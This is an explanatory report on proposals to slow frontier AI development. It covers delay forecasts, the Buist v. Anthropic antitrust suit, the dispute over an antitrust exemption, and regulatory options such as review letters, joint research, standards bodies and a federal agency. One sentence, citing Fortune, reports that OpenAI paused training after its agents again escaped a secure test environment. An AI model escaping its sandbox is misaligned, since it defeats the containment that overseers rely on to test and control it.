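Making developers wait before using a new model for research would delay automation more than postponing a training run, because the wait delays each generation of models in turn rather than interrupting progress once. If developers kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland's group expects full automation of that research to come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the group estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and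 a half to five months for white-collar work. It assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

The two-to-three-day estimate therefore reflects the kind of delay Anthropic chose more than the limits of acting alone. A developer could achieve more alone by slowing all its research for longer. In Gan's model, though, even a permanent slowdown by one developer reduced the risk far less than a slowdown by all three. A developer that slowed down alone would also bear most of the commercial cost.

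Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, Parekh reported, citing Reuters. Investors may have expected a six-week delay to cost the company little, or they may have been reacting to something else, because the price had been volatile since the listing. They might respond differently to a delay long enough to produce the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. If each delay like this one gains two or three days, it would take more than 100 of them to gain a year.

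Companies have also stopped work after something went wrong. In late September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A developer that has just had an accident has its own reasons to stop, whatever its rivals do, but stopping before an accident is harder. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading developer that expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way it could verify.

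If every developer makes that promise, nobody has to stop first. They still need to agree on a date, what each will stop doing and how the others will check. That agreement creates their greatest antitrust risk. A company that slows down alone has little to fear from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it makes no agreement with a competitor.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. In Buist v. Anthropic, in the federal court for Northern California, they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which the subscribers say would make paid subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and ask for an injunction and triple damages.

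The plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan quotes them describing an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat the essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance and Lehane's remark about the talks as confirmation. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew coordination might be illegal. According to the writer Amee Vanderpool, the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development.

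The public record makes it easy to prove what the executives said, but it is harder to prove that they agreed to anything definite. A tacit agreement can be enough, but Amodei's proposal didn't specify how much anyone should slow down or when, and an executive can welcome that idea without promising to delay any model. The plaintiffs also sued so soon that they may struggle to show that any subscriber had lost anything. Anthropic's later delay gives them a slowdown to cite, but they would still have to prove that Anthropic was carrying out an agreement rather than making its own decision.

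The companies would be in much more legal danger if they did sign an agreement to pause. They would want to argue that a race is unsafe, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society barred engineers from discussing prices with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, even where public safety is at stake. Developers could reply that customers want safe models and that a pause would improve the product. But an agreement on how to test a model would be easier to defend legally than an agreement on when to build it.

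The US government has treated an agreement to slow innovation as an antitrust offence before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the claim. The carmakers had allegedly delayed something that would protect the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying something they consider dangerous. That moral difference is large, but it might matter little under antitrust law, which is about competition.

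Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. If 50 million subscribers each lost $10 because of a slowdown, the damages would be $500 million, which the court would triple to $1.5 billion. A company with only a 5% chance of losing, by its own estimate, would still face an expected loss of $75 million, not counting legal fees. Lawfare argued that both real and perceived legal uncertainty stop developers from working together on safety.

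The case was two days old when Stan wrote about it. An antitrust class action normally takes many months to reach even a ruling on whether it can proceed, so the complaint's allegations are still untested. The plaintiffs object to companies coordinating without an antitrust exemption, but not to companies asking Congress for one or for regulation.

### The argument over a waiver

The disagreement about a waiver is partly over how broad it should be. In his essay, Amodei asked for permission to hold certain conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching both Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. The narrower waiver might let safety teams compare test results and discuss what a pause would involve, but the companies would still need legal protection to carry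 out a pause.

The administration complains that the leading developers want a legal exemption to protect their moat, business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity because they were asking for stricter safety rules and freedom from antitrust law at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company that wanted to hold back its competitors could make both requests, but so could a sincere one, because Congress may take years to pass safety rules and an exemption would let developers act in the meantime.

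Whether a slowdown helps the leaders depends on who has to obey it. If the leaders are six months ahead of a new laboratory and only they agree to stop for three months, the newcomer can halve the gap. If the government makes everybody stop, the gap stays at six months, and it may grow if the government also requires expensive tests that a small company can barely afford. The accusation that the leaders want to shield themselves from competition therefore fits costly rules for everyone better than a private pause among the leaders, unless their real aim is to stop competing with each other.

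In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raised that possibility about Anthropic. He agreed that commercial pressure was making AI more dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to list its shares. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Hanley, of the Open Markets Institute, and Rao dismissed the request for an exemption as a ruse. They did not object to the safety talks themselves, and set out to show how the talks could be structured until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

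In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust specialists for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of these unnamed contributors also opposed an exemption, and more of them wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries had long used safety to justify standards that hurt competition. Another cited the engineers' case and worried that if safety could excuse a restraint, courts would soon have to weigh every other social goal too. That contributor preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. One opponent of an exemption wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that the leading developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. At least one contributor thought companies needed an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

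Congress has considered a much smaller step. In July 2026, Senators Banks, a Republican, and Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill that would exempt AI developers from antitrust law when they share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). A 2015 law created a similar exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The bill could protect a developer that warned its rivals about a new way to steal models, but it would not protect an agreement to train fewer models.

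### Letters from the antitrust agencies

Developers could make many safety agreements without a new antitrust exemption or a reduction in the number of developers. They could, for example, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The FTC gives similar advice in its advisory opinions. In 2000 the Justice Department used a review letter to clear an electricity industry plan to share cybersecurity information. The agencies can also act quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic they promised to respond to urgent requests within a week.

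A letter could cover developers that want to share test results, report dangerous incidents or test each other's models. They would have to describe the plan before starting it, and should keep prices, customers and release dates out of the discussion. The Justice Department and FTC could help more companies at once by issuing general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Another Lawfare article proposes that they restore and update the guidelines, with an assurance that the agencies will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

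The Justice Department could in theory send a letter approving a pause, but this would give developers limited protection. The department can reverse its position, and a letter doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue. An administration that accuses the companies of trying to keep out competitors also seems unlikely to send one.

The government has a stronger power under the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that take part get a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to help suppliers of medical equipment coordinate. To use it for a pause, the administration would have to decide that slowing AI serves national defence. President Trump has instead rejected calls to regulate AI and described efforts to limit it as part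 of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune.

### Joint research

Developers could also do safety research together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984, requires courts to judge a qualifying joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of making a written agreement, a plaintiff that wins can normally recover only its actual losses. In the example with 50 million subscribers, that would reduce damages from $1.5 billion to $500 million.

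The law suits a shared laboratory that studies why models deceive their users, or a joint project to build better tests. It could probably also cover mutual testing, if the companies set it up as joint research and exchanged only the information that the work required. However, the law's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. Three developers could register a project to find out when a model is too dangerous to train, but the law would not protect a promise to pause their own training until the project finished.

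### Standards bodies

A standards body could write common rules for testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting accidents. One of the Chamber's contributors thought such a body could address safety concerns within existing antitrust law. Companies outside the leading group could take part, and a newcomer would benefit from knowing in advance which tests its customers expected. A registered standards organisation also gets some of the protection that Congress gave to joint research, but the participating companies do not.

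Those companies can still break the law if they use the process against a competitor. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to vote down a rival's plastic pipe. They argued that plastic was a fire risk, but the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from antitrust law. A body run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also be suspected of shutting out competitors if it adopted a test that only their models could pass.

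Developers could use a standard to delay dangerous models without setting a common timetable. If the standard required every model to pass a test showing that it wouldn't help people make biological weapons, a developer whose model failed would have to do more work before release, while developers whose models passed could go ahead. But a rule that nobody may train a larger model for six months limits how much companies produce, regardless of how safe each model is. If a standards body voluntarily adopted such a rule, its members would face much the same legal problem as if they had agreed to a pause among themselves.

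### Binding regulation

Regulation can include a pause because companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. They can also lobby for the law together. The Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to government from antitrust liability since 1961. A regulator can impose the same limit on 30 developers as on three.

The heads of the leading developers want different kinds of regulator. By July 2026 Amodei favoured a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, that would have the power from the start to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He had argued for binding rules the month before in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but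 might later become a condition for selling a model. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, and deny those that did not comply access to frontier models and markets.

Amodei's agency could order a pause. Hassabis's body could safely order one only after the government made the body's rules compulsory, because until then its members would be voluntarily agreeing to restrict themselves. Altman's forum might reach developers that American law can't, but it would need many governments to join.

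In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release. It would also impose the 60-to-90-day wait before a more capable model could help build the next one. Every developer would have to wait, so none would need a promise from its rivals. Lifland supported most of this but expected arguments over when to block a model, because researchers cannot yet reliably measure the danger.

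An American law would not slow Chinese developers, which is partly why Amodei rejects a full pause. Lifland's impression is that Amodei thinks the United States can make the risk very small mostly by slowing down at home. Lifland disagrees, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing America's lead. The American and Chinese governments have so far taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.
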